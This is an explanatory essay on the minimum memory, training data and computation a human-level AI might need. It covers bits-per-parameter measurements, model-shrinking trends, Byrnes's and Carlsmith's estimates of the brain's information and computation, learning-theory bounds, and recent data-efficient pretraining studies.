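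### Small or fast

The shortest program may also be far too slow to use. A program of a few kilobytes could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but this would take longer than the sun will last. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a network of under 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level. Such a network takes up perhaps 100 megabytes and answers in a fraction of a second. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, chess programmers have gone further and stored the results of perfect play in tables, which fill more than 15 terabytes but let a player simply look up the answer.

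On fixed hardware, a program has to fit in memory and finish in time, so the shortest program that works is often not the best one. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs on a 286, a chip from 1982, and matches a human mind. Byrnes doubts it. The 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that this is too little to hold the knowledge a person uses and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge whenever it is needed.

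Ordinary language models use every parameter to process each token, so larger models need more computation. *Information Capacity* (2025), which measures how well models compress text relative to the computation they use, finds that larger models in a series predict text better but need more computation to run. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models could store only about 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter. A minimum on the memory a model needs therefore implies only a much lower minimum on the computation for each token.

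### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity by generating biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and so on, about 48 bits of information not counting the name. Because the facts were random, a network could not infer them and had to store them. The researchers calculated how many bits a network had stored from how accurately it predicted the names and facts. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Changes to the architecture made little difference. With 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter.

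Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter with a simpler design. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token had 2,048 possible values, so a string contained 704 bits. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the trained model. As they added strings, this reduction grew and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters. This is a lower bound on how much the model can store, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

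The two figures probably differ because Morris and colleagues' models only had to reproduce fixed strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's had to extract facts from sentences with varied wording. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random labels. No single figure applies to every case, but 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter is a reasonable range for a well-trained language model.

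Most parameters take up 16 bits of memory, so much of that space holds no knowledge. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models to 8 bits without reducing capacity. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, even though 4 bits could in principle hold the original 2 bits of knowledge. Better rounding methods may recover some of that loss.

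A parameter cannot hold more information than the bits that record it. If a full model holds 2 bits of knowledge per parameter and stores its weights in 16 bits each, perfect packing would shrink it by a factor of 8, and any further compression would lose knowledge. Developers sometimes compress models below 2 bits per parameter and still find them useful, presumably because the models weren't full or their users don't miss what was lost.

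### Small models that match older large ones

Models of a given capability have shrunk much faster than storing more information in each parameter would alone allow. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every 3.3 months. In their example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 matched one with 7 billion from September 2023.

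In 2025 Epoch AI found that models of up to 40 billion parameters, small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag in ability may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

The 3.3-month halving time looks too short to describe the longer trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge and reasoning. That is a tenfold reduction in about three years, or a halving every 11 months. At a halving every 3.3 months, a model with under 50 million parameters would have matched the 2023 model.

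Li's main result is that this shrinking does not extend to obscure facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including some that asked what year a little-known institution opened. If the year could be any of about 500, it takes 9 bits to store, and a model that has not stored it cannot work it out by reasoning. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did no better, within the margin of error, than older ones of the same size. If facts had compressed as fast as Xiao and colleagues' trend implies, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

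The relation with size results partly from how Li selected the questions, dropping any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. The lack of progress over time is more informative, though it doesn't prove that the models have no room for more facts. The obscure facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the models to learn them. Still, the lack of progress fits the idea that better algorithms save space on skills but little or none on arbitrary facts.

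### How much a person has learned

A human brain gives a rough idea of how much information a generally capable system needs. Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 10¹¹ bits of learned information, or roughly 10 gigabytes. That limit is about a thousandth of what the brain would hold if each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, stored one bit.

Byrnes starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and guesses that its 175 billion parameters would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person, which leaves 1 gigabyte for the person. Based on brain scans and injuries, he thinks this kind of knowledge occupies at least 10% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If the rest stores information just as densely, the whole cortex holds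 10 gigabytes. As a check, 10 gigabytes is also what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thinks is, if anything, too high.

The measured capacities roughly support Byrnes's estimate of how much information GPT-3 can hold. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold at most 350 to 630 billion bits, or 44 to 79 gigabytes, somewhat less than Byrnes assumed. No such measurement supports the factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person, and the result depends directly on that factor.

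Byrnes suggests that the brain might need a thousand synapses for each bit because synapses compute as well as store, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand of them. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field, while an image-recognition network can use the same parameters everywhere.

The most concrete objection is that some people have exceptional memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes puts that at about 3 gigabytes of compressed text but concedes it could be substantially more. In 2024 he called the 10-gigabyte limit "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits.

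Another objection is that a brain may need much more capacity to learn than to store what it ends up knowing. One commenter on the post argued that Byrnes assumes his conclusion by treating a language model's contents as sufficient for human-level language. Byrnes now accepts that spare capacity matters for learning, perhaps because a brain has to track a vast number of hypotheses, most of which turn out to be false. He thinks developers could discard the false ones after training and compress the rest into a much smaller model. Xiao and colleagues' results are a little discouraging, since they found that models made by pruning or distillation usually performed worse for their size than the originals.

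Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, accepts that the brain's true information content is probably far below its synapse count. He denies that this makes a small program possible, because he thinks a circuit that runs efficiently is never compact. For example, a compact neural network that encodes a three-dimensional scene uses all its parameters to compute a single point, while a much larger search tree looks up only a few entries. Byrnes replies that if the brain used extra synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, and his own rough estimate suggests it gets less. That comparison depends on how many operations the brain performs, which is very uncertain.

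If 10¹¹ bits is right, a language model would need between 28 billion parameters (at 3.6 bits each) and 50 billion (at 2 bits each) to hold as much as a person. With Byrnes's looser limit of 10¹² bits, it would need 280 to 500 billion. The largest model in Li's comparison has 1.6 trillion parameters. At today's bits per parameter, it could be 32 to 57 times smaller and still hold as much as a person under the lower estimate, but only about 3 to 6 times smaller under the higher one.

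Byrnes wanted to know whether a gaming PC could run a human-level AI. Fifty billion parameters at 8 bits each take up 50 gigabytes, about twice the memory of the 24-gigabyte graphics card he had in mind. His 10 gigabytes of knowledge would fit on that card only if developers found a much denser way to store it than current networks use.

### Facts and reasoning

A program doesn't need to keep every fact in its network if it can look some of them up. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That would fill a network of 7 billion parameters, but it would also fit on a cheap memory stick. Moving facts to a disk frees fast memory and means the network no longer has to process them for every word, though the machine still has to hold the same total amount of information.

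Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and those for language itself. If a large share of them store facts, a small model that can look facts up in a good library might do nearly as well as a large model. But Li's test measures only facts, so it doesn't show how large the other two shares are.

Chess gives some reason to expect a small core. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. He thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows by how much. He finds it conceivable that a mind designed for science could outdo people at it while being no more sophisticated than a crow's.

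But a library helps only a reader who knows what to look for. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who feels no connection to a painting until Alice reminds him of a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade. Bob had the memory, but the painting didn't bring it to mind. A program that stored almost no facts itself would often miss such connections, because it could not notice that a problem resembles something it has never read. Much expert knowledge, such as a mathematician's sense of which methods tend to work on which problems, is also hard to classify as either fact or skill.

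Byrnes estimates that the language-related tenth of the cortex holds about 10¹⁰ bits, including factual knowledge. Storing that would take 3 to 5 billion parameters, which gives a rough size for a system that needs no eyes or body. Models of that size already exist but cannot do a scientist's work. If the estimate is about right, they have enough capacity, and fall short because of what they have stored or how they use it.

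## The limits of learning from data: how few examples can suffice

A model large enough to store everything a person knows must still acquire that knowledge, mostly from training examples. Information theory sets a minimum on how many examples a learner needs, and for language that minimum seems to be far below what developers use today. But a learner that uses so little data may need far more computation.

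### Counting hypotheses

In the game of twenty questions, the yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ objects, or about a million, because there are only that many possible sequences of answers. The same limit applies to a learning program. To pick the right one of 2ᵏ hypotheses, it needs at least k bits of information, so if each example provides at most c bits about which hypothesis is right, the program needs at least k/c examples.

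Fano's inequality, from the 1950s, extends this to a learner that is sometimes wrong. If the learner may name the wrong hypothesis with a probability of at most δ, the number of examples n must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\,k - 1}{c}$$

If k = 1,000, each example provides a tenth of a bit, and the learner has a 10% chance of error, it needs at least 8,990 examples. The inequality assumes that all hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, that the examples are independent given the hypothesis, and that only the exact hypothesis counts as right. Under these assumptions, it applies to every algorithm, however much computation the algorithm uses.

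Often a hypothesis that is nearly right will do. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, from 1984, gives a number of examples that is enough for this. Suppose the right hypothesis is among the 2ᵏ, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples. A hypothesis that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits n random examples with a probability below e^(−εn). There are at most 2ᵏ such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them still fits is below 2ᵏ times e^(−εn). Setting this chance equal to δ gives

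$$n = \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For k = 1,000, an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, about 70,000 examples are enough. Learning from data is possible because this number grows with k rather than 2ᵏ. But the examples must come from the same distribution as the later test cases, and the formula doesn't include the time needed to find a hypothesis that fits.

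### A learner that considers every program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose hypotheses are all possible programs. Each program gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

If a program of K bits produces the data, this learner makes at most K wrong predictions, however long it runs. The programs' weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the programs that predicted wrongly held at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them. After K mistakes, at most 2^(−K) is left. The correct program alone has that much weight and is never discarded, so the learner can't make another mistake.

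Many sources are partly random, and then no learner can predict every bit. The fair comparison is with a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities from the start. Solomonoff's learner does worse than this predictor by a limited total amount:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}_t - \text{loss}^{*}_t\right] \le K(\mu)$$

Here loss* is the informed predictor's loss in bits, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source μ, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the learner can have an expected extra loss of 0.1 bits or more on at most 10,000 predictions in an endless sequence. Those predictions can come at any point in the sequence, since a source can change its behaviour after a billion steps.

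An ideal learner therefore needs little data in a simple world, but it needs unlimited computation. It can't always tell whether a program will ever produce the next bit, because no general method can decide whether a program will stop. Even with a time limit for each program, it would have to run more than 10³⁰¹ programs to try all those of up to 1,000 bits. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" also penalises programs for running slowly, which makes the predictions computable but less accurate.

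### Why every bound depends on a prior

A learner that treats all hypotheses alike learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible cases. If the learner has seen the right answers to 1,000 of them, any way of filling in the other 24 fits what it has seen, and for each unseen case, exactly half of those ways have the answer yes. If they are all equally likely, no learner can do better than chance on the unseen cases.

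David Wolpert proved general versions of this "no-free-lunch" theorem in the 1990s. The counting bound gives the same result. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for the task and each example carries one bit, so the learner needs all 1,024 examples.

To do better, a learner needs a prior, which gives some hypotheses more weight than others before the learner sees any data. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs. (Any prior over infinitely many programs has to favour some of them, because equal weights would add up to infinity.) But which programs are short depends on the programming language. If a translator between two languages is a billion bits long, switching languages can raise the bound on the learner's errors by a billion bits.

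Training also gives a model a prior for whatever it learns next. A large language model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, which an untrained network cannot do. A figure for sample efficiency therefore means little unless we know what the learner started with. That starting knowledge takes up memory, which is limited on a fixed machine, and somebody had to write it into the program or extract it from earlier data.

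### What the data set and what the learner sets

In the scaling law for language models, B/D^b is the error from too little data and E is the irreducible loss. If E is the entropy of the text, every good learner should have the same E. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this. It compared three ways to train on scarce text and estimated how each would improve with more text. The fitted values of E were close together, at 2.7 to 2.8 bits per token, and so were the exponents b, at 0.23 to 0.24. If E and b are the same for every method, a better method lowers only B. With an exponent of 0.235, lowering B by a third cuts the data needed 5.6-fold at every scale.

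These floors are extrapolated a long way from at most 1.6 billion tokens, so their agreement is weak evidence. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models on up to 30 billion distinct tokens of a different text collection. Their best estimate of E was 1.9 bits per token, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.3.

The exponent b also seems to depend mostly on the text. In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues derived it from two statistics of the text. The first is the correlation between two tokens, which weakens with the distance n between them in proportion to n^(−β). The second is the uncertainty about the next token that remains after n tokens of context but that longer context could remove, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ).

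Correlations measured on D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D. A learner can therefore detect them only up to the distance at which n^(−β) has fallen to 1/√D, and it can't yet make use of context beyond that distance. Solving for n and putting the result into n^(−γ) gives

$$\text{excess loss} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

If β were 1 and γ were 0.5, for example, the exponent would be 0.25. Sixteen times as much text would let the learner use context four times as long and would halve its excess loss. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the exponents of small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. If it holds for larger models, a better architecture that still learns from correlations in this way will mainly lower B.

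The exponent for the number of parameters depends more on the learner. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore traced it to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves the error from this interference for a wide range of feature statistics.

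Extra parameters can replace only some of the data. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has pointed out that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of 10. With the original exponents, lack of data causes about 55% of the reducible error in a model of the best size for its computing budget. An infinitely large model has no error from its size, so it can reach the same loss with 1.8 times as much error from lack of data, which takes 8.6 times less data. A larger saving requires a learner with a lower B or a higher b.

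### Patterns that no fast program can find

Some of the unpredictability that looks irreducible may come from patterns that take too much computation to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a seed of, say, 128 bits into an endless stream of bits. Solomonoff's learner would predict the stream almost perfectly after a limited number of mistakes, because the generator and its seed together make a short program. But if the generator is secure, a learner with a realistic amount of computation will never do noticeably better than chance, however much of the stream it sees.

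This is an extreme case of a gap between statistical and computational limits, where the data contain the answer but no known fast algorithm can extract it. The standard example is the planted clique problem. In a network of a million people where any two are friends with a probability of one half, the largest group of mutual friends that arises by chance has about 33 people. If someone then makes 40 of the people all friends with each other, the network contains enough information to identify them, because no other group of mutual friends is as large. But there are about 10¹⁹² groups of 40 to check.

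A faster method is to look for people with unusually many friends. Being in the planted group gives a person about 20 extra friends, which is hard to notice when totals vary by about 500 in either direction. The best-known fast methods need a group of roughly 1,000, the square root of the population, which is large enough for membership to add about 500 friends.

In sparse principal component analysis, the task is to find a pattern that involves only s of d measured variables. An exhaustive search needs a number of examples proportional to s times the logarithm of d, while the known fast methods need about s². With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is roughly 900 examples against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed that a fast method that closed this gap would also find planted cliques of sizes that researchers believe no fast method can find.

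That belief is unproven, and proving it would also settle the P versus NP problem, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find the largest group of mutual friends in any network. The evidence for it is therefore indirect. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population.

Researchers also use a shortcut to predict which problems of this kind are hard. If no low-degree polynomial in the data can detect the pattern, they take this as a sign that no fast algorithm can. In 2025 Rares-Darius Buhai and colleagues disproved a general form of this assumption by constructing problems that look hard by this test but can be solved much faster than it implies. Their construction doesn't help find planted cliques, but it is a reason to treat such predictions with some caution.

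Nobody knows how much of the structure of ordinary text would take an impossible search to find. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so a learner that starts with whatever children start with can pick up at least the basics of language without such a search.

### How much text 10¹¹ bits would take

The counting bound gives a rough minimum for language. A token is about four characters long and English carries about 1 bit per character, so a token carries about 4 bits. If a person has learned at most about 10¹¹ bits, as the estimate from the brain's capacity suggests, a learner needs at least 2.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens to acquire as much. According to an essay on sample efficiency that discusses Byrnes's views, current training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens. At 10 to 50 trillion, they are 400 to 2,000 times this minimum.

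The sum treats all 4 bits as useful, but much of the information in a token is noise, such as the choice between two synonyms, which tells the reader little about any other text. The scaling law offers a way to subtract it. If E is the true entropy, the information that a text holds about its source is at most the excess of a model's loss over E, added up over all the tokens. For a very large model that reads each token once, this is

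$$\int_0^D \frac{B}{t^{\,b}}\,dt = \frac{B}{1-b}\,D^{\,1-b}$$

In the original fit, B was about 411 and loss was measured in nats (1.44 bits each). After 25 billion tokens, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, a quarter of the 10¹¹-bit target. It reaches the target after about 170 billion tokens. Current training sets are 60 to 300 times larger than that. The limit applies to every learner, though it would be looser if the true entropy were lower than the fitted E, and denser text such as textbooks could hold more information per token.

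Other omissions could raise or lower the estimate. The figure of 10¹¹ bits is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. A collection of 170 billion tokens would contain plenty that no single person knows and lack much that somebody needs. But a learner needs no data for what it can work out itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and, by playing millions of games against itself, learned to play far better than any person.

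The largest omission is computation. A model with 50 billion parameters that read 170 billion tokens once would use about 5 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is 200 times less than a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But no known method learns that much in one reading, and most known ways to learn more from the same text require more computation per token.

### Training with little text and much computation

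Kim and colleagues gave each method the same 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on computation. The usual methods soon stopped helping, because models trained on the text too many times, or given too many parameters, began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text.

The first remedy was weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the two remedies together would perform as well as the standard method with 5.17 times as much data. The best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard method with 3.75 times as much data.

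This took a great deal of computation. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters and go through the text once. If each of the five models went through it 16 times, as the paper's rule of thumb for ensembles implies, training them took about 11,000 times as much computation as training that small model. Running the result can take less computation. The researchers had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on both the generated and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the improvement.

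The same paper reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for further training on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens outscored a model trained on 73 billion. But the larger run used standard settings. Even without averaging models, better settings and repeated passes over the 4 billion tokens raised the average score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Some of the 17.5-fold gain therefore comes from tuning used only for the smaller runs.

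Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took the idea further, citing Solomonoff's weighted vote as their inspiration. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes through the text. Each new copy learned from the predictions of the one before, and the final system took a weighted average of many copies. After 256 passes in total, it did as well as a standard method given about 12 times as much data. Continuing to 960 passes, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, took nearly four times as much computation and raised that multiple by less than a tenth, to 12.9.

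Qin and colleagues measured how quickly such returns diminish when a single model is trained repeatedly on the same text. Using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, they calculated how many fresh tokens the repetition was worth and found that the number levels off. By their fitted formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, repeated training can never be worth more than a single pass over about five times as much text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes they tested, the formula gives a limit of about 2.5 times.

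That limit applies to training repeatedly on the same documents, and other methods can exceed it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that adding rephrased versions of the documents lowered the estimated best loss for an ensemble of unlimited size by at least another 0.12.

Another approach uses connections between documents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, searched a collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program based on it. They trained a model to write the second document of a pair from the first, used it to generate billions of tokens of new text, and trained a model of 3 billion parameters on both the real and new text. In the smaller experiment, with 10 billion tokens of real text, this model's average accuracy on question-answering tests was 2.3 percentage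 points higher than that of a model trained only on repetitions of the real text. That was 42% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text.

With 50 billion tokens of real text, the model gained 0.8 points. This was 48% of the improvement in the comparison model, which had just under ten times as much real text. An outside model had found the matching pairs, so some of the information came from outside the collection.

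Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final training runs, but their method also needs computation before those runs. The model that writes the new text is built from a fully trained model, which requires an additional training run. In the smaller experiment, writing the text took 2,500 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, while a training run took 11,000 hours on Google's v5p chips. A B200 is rated about five times as fast as a v5p, so the writing used about as much chip capacity as a training run.

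In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) seemed to have found an improvement that required almost no extra resources. Before training a model on any text, they trained it on 164 million tokens from cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a local rule. Each sequence came from a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence. The researchers hoped this would give the model a useful prior for language.

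The models then trained on 4 to 98 billion tokens of ordinary text (web pages, mathematics or code). They ended with a perplexity about 4 to 6% lower than models without the warm-up. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a reduction in loss of about 0.04 to 0.06. They reached the other models' final loss with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including those from the automata. The warm-up added at most about 4% to the number of tokens.

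The gain has not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and at first got a similar result, 5.4% lower perplexity. They then changed the size of the random starting values for the model's word representations. This alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9%, and the difference between the two models disappeared. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that in some setups a similar warm-up helped in one training run and hurt in another.

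Stern and colleagues did find that a warm-up on automata improved predictions when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting values, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When the warm-up and the training on text had to share a fixed amount of computation, the warm-up never improved predictions of ordinary text, and rereading 100 million tokens of real text worked better than any of the artificial data. The gains in data efficiency that have held up so far all require a lot of extra computation, which a fixed machine can supply only by running for longer.

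## How much computation the human brain does, and whether it is close to optimal

Researchers often use the human brain to estimate how much computation learning needs, because the brain can learn everything a person can do. Any number of operations that is enough to do the brain's work is an upper bound on the minimum needed for that work. The minimum could be much lower, since the brain may not work in the most efficient way.

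Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for such a number for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary, Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have only one bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. If it is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks can do the job of the steel. The brain is like the steel bridge because its cells don't perform floating-point operations.

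### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's cells. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. Each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. If each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model at each synapse it reaches, the total is

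$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total, and the upper figure of 100 allows for complications. A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. The top of that range would be enough for a detailed electrical model of every cell, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

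Synapses also change as a person learns, and the brain has other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that drift between cells. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning plausibly fits within the same range. He doubts the other signals add much, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

The true requirement could fall above or below the range. One research group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron accurately, and if every neuron took that much computation, the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. The requirement could also be lower, because many neurons may be redundant and evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells without redesigning it from scratch. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more convincing.

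His other methods start from a part of the brain, from its wiring or from its energy supply.

| Starting point | Whole brain, in FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, compared with an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication, compared with one Nvidia V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
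| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy, with 8-bit operations at Landauer's limit | At most about 10²¹ |

The first three rows come from the functional method, which finds a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales up its computation to the whole brain. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with a classifier that uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle case, a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and the task occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the factor of 100 and the share of the brain "very made-up".

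The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and assumes that a well-designed machine balances this speed against its computing power. Carlsmith reports two such estimates without having checked them. The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts, which at Landauer's limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary FLOP erases several bits, so an ordinary computer with the same power supply could not exceed about 10²¹ FLOP per second. A computation can in theory avoid most erasures, so this isn't a strict ceiling on what the brain does.

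Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Neuroscience can't support a much more precise estimate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

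### A lifetime of learning

A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their brain has used 10²⁴ FLOP to learn everything they know, including how to walk and see. Carlsmith's full range for the mechanistic method gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training the largest AI models now takes considerably more computation than the central figure for a human lifetime. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

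If the central figure is right, a system could learn what a person learns with at least 100 times less computation than the largest training runs use. This doesn't mean that current training is 100 times less efficient than a brain, because models and people learn different things. A frontier model learns far more facts than any person and reads dozens of languages, while a person learns to handle objects and find their way around a city. The central figure is also uncertain. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime would take 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as training a frontier model.

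The central figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is also the proposed international cap on training runs, so a training method as efficient as the brain's could produce human-level AI without exceeding that cap.

### The case for a single graphics card

Byrnes, who put the brain's learned information at 10 to 100 gigabytes, also thinks Carlsmith's estimate of its computation is too high. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and generous rounding. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He counts 1 FLOP for each and suspects that even this is too much, citing a model in which groups of synapses perform only simple logical operations such as AND and OR.

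He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. The Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz, shows how large the difference can be. A programmer trying to reproduce the console exactly struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, but less faithful versions had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, which were about 100 times slower.

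Byrnes thinks a similar saving, perhaps also a factor of 100, is available for the brain, though he doesn't try to derive the number. That would lower the requirement to 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per second, so he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do 8.3 × 10¹³, and he concludes one such card could probably run a human-level AI at human speed.

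*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) guesses that one gaming card would also be enough to train such a system from scratch. At the estimated 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a human lifetime comes to 10²³ FLOP, which would take the card almost 40 years. Finishing in a year would require about 40 times less computation, so the claim depends on the unproven saving from not imitating neurons.

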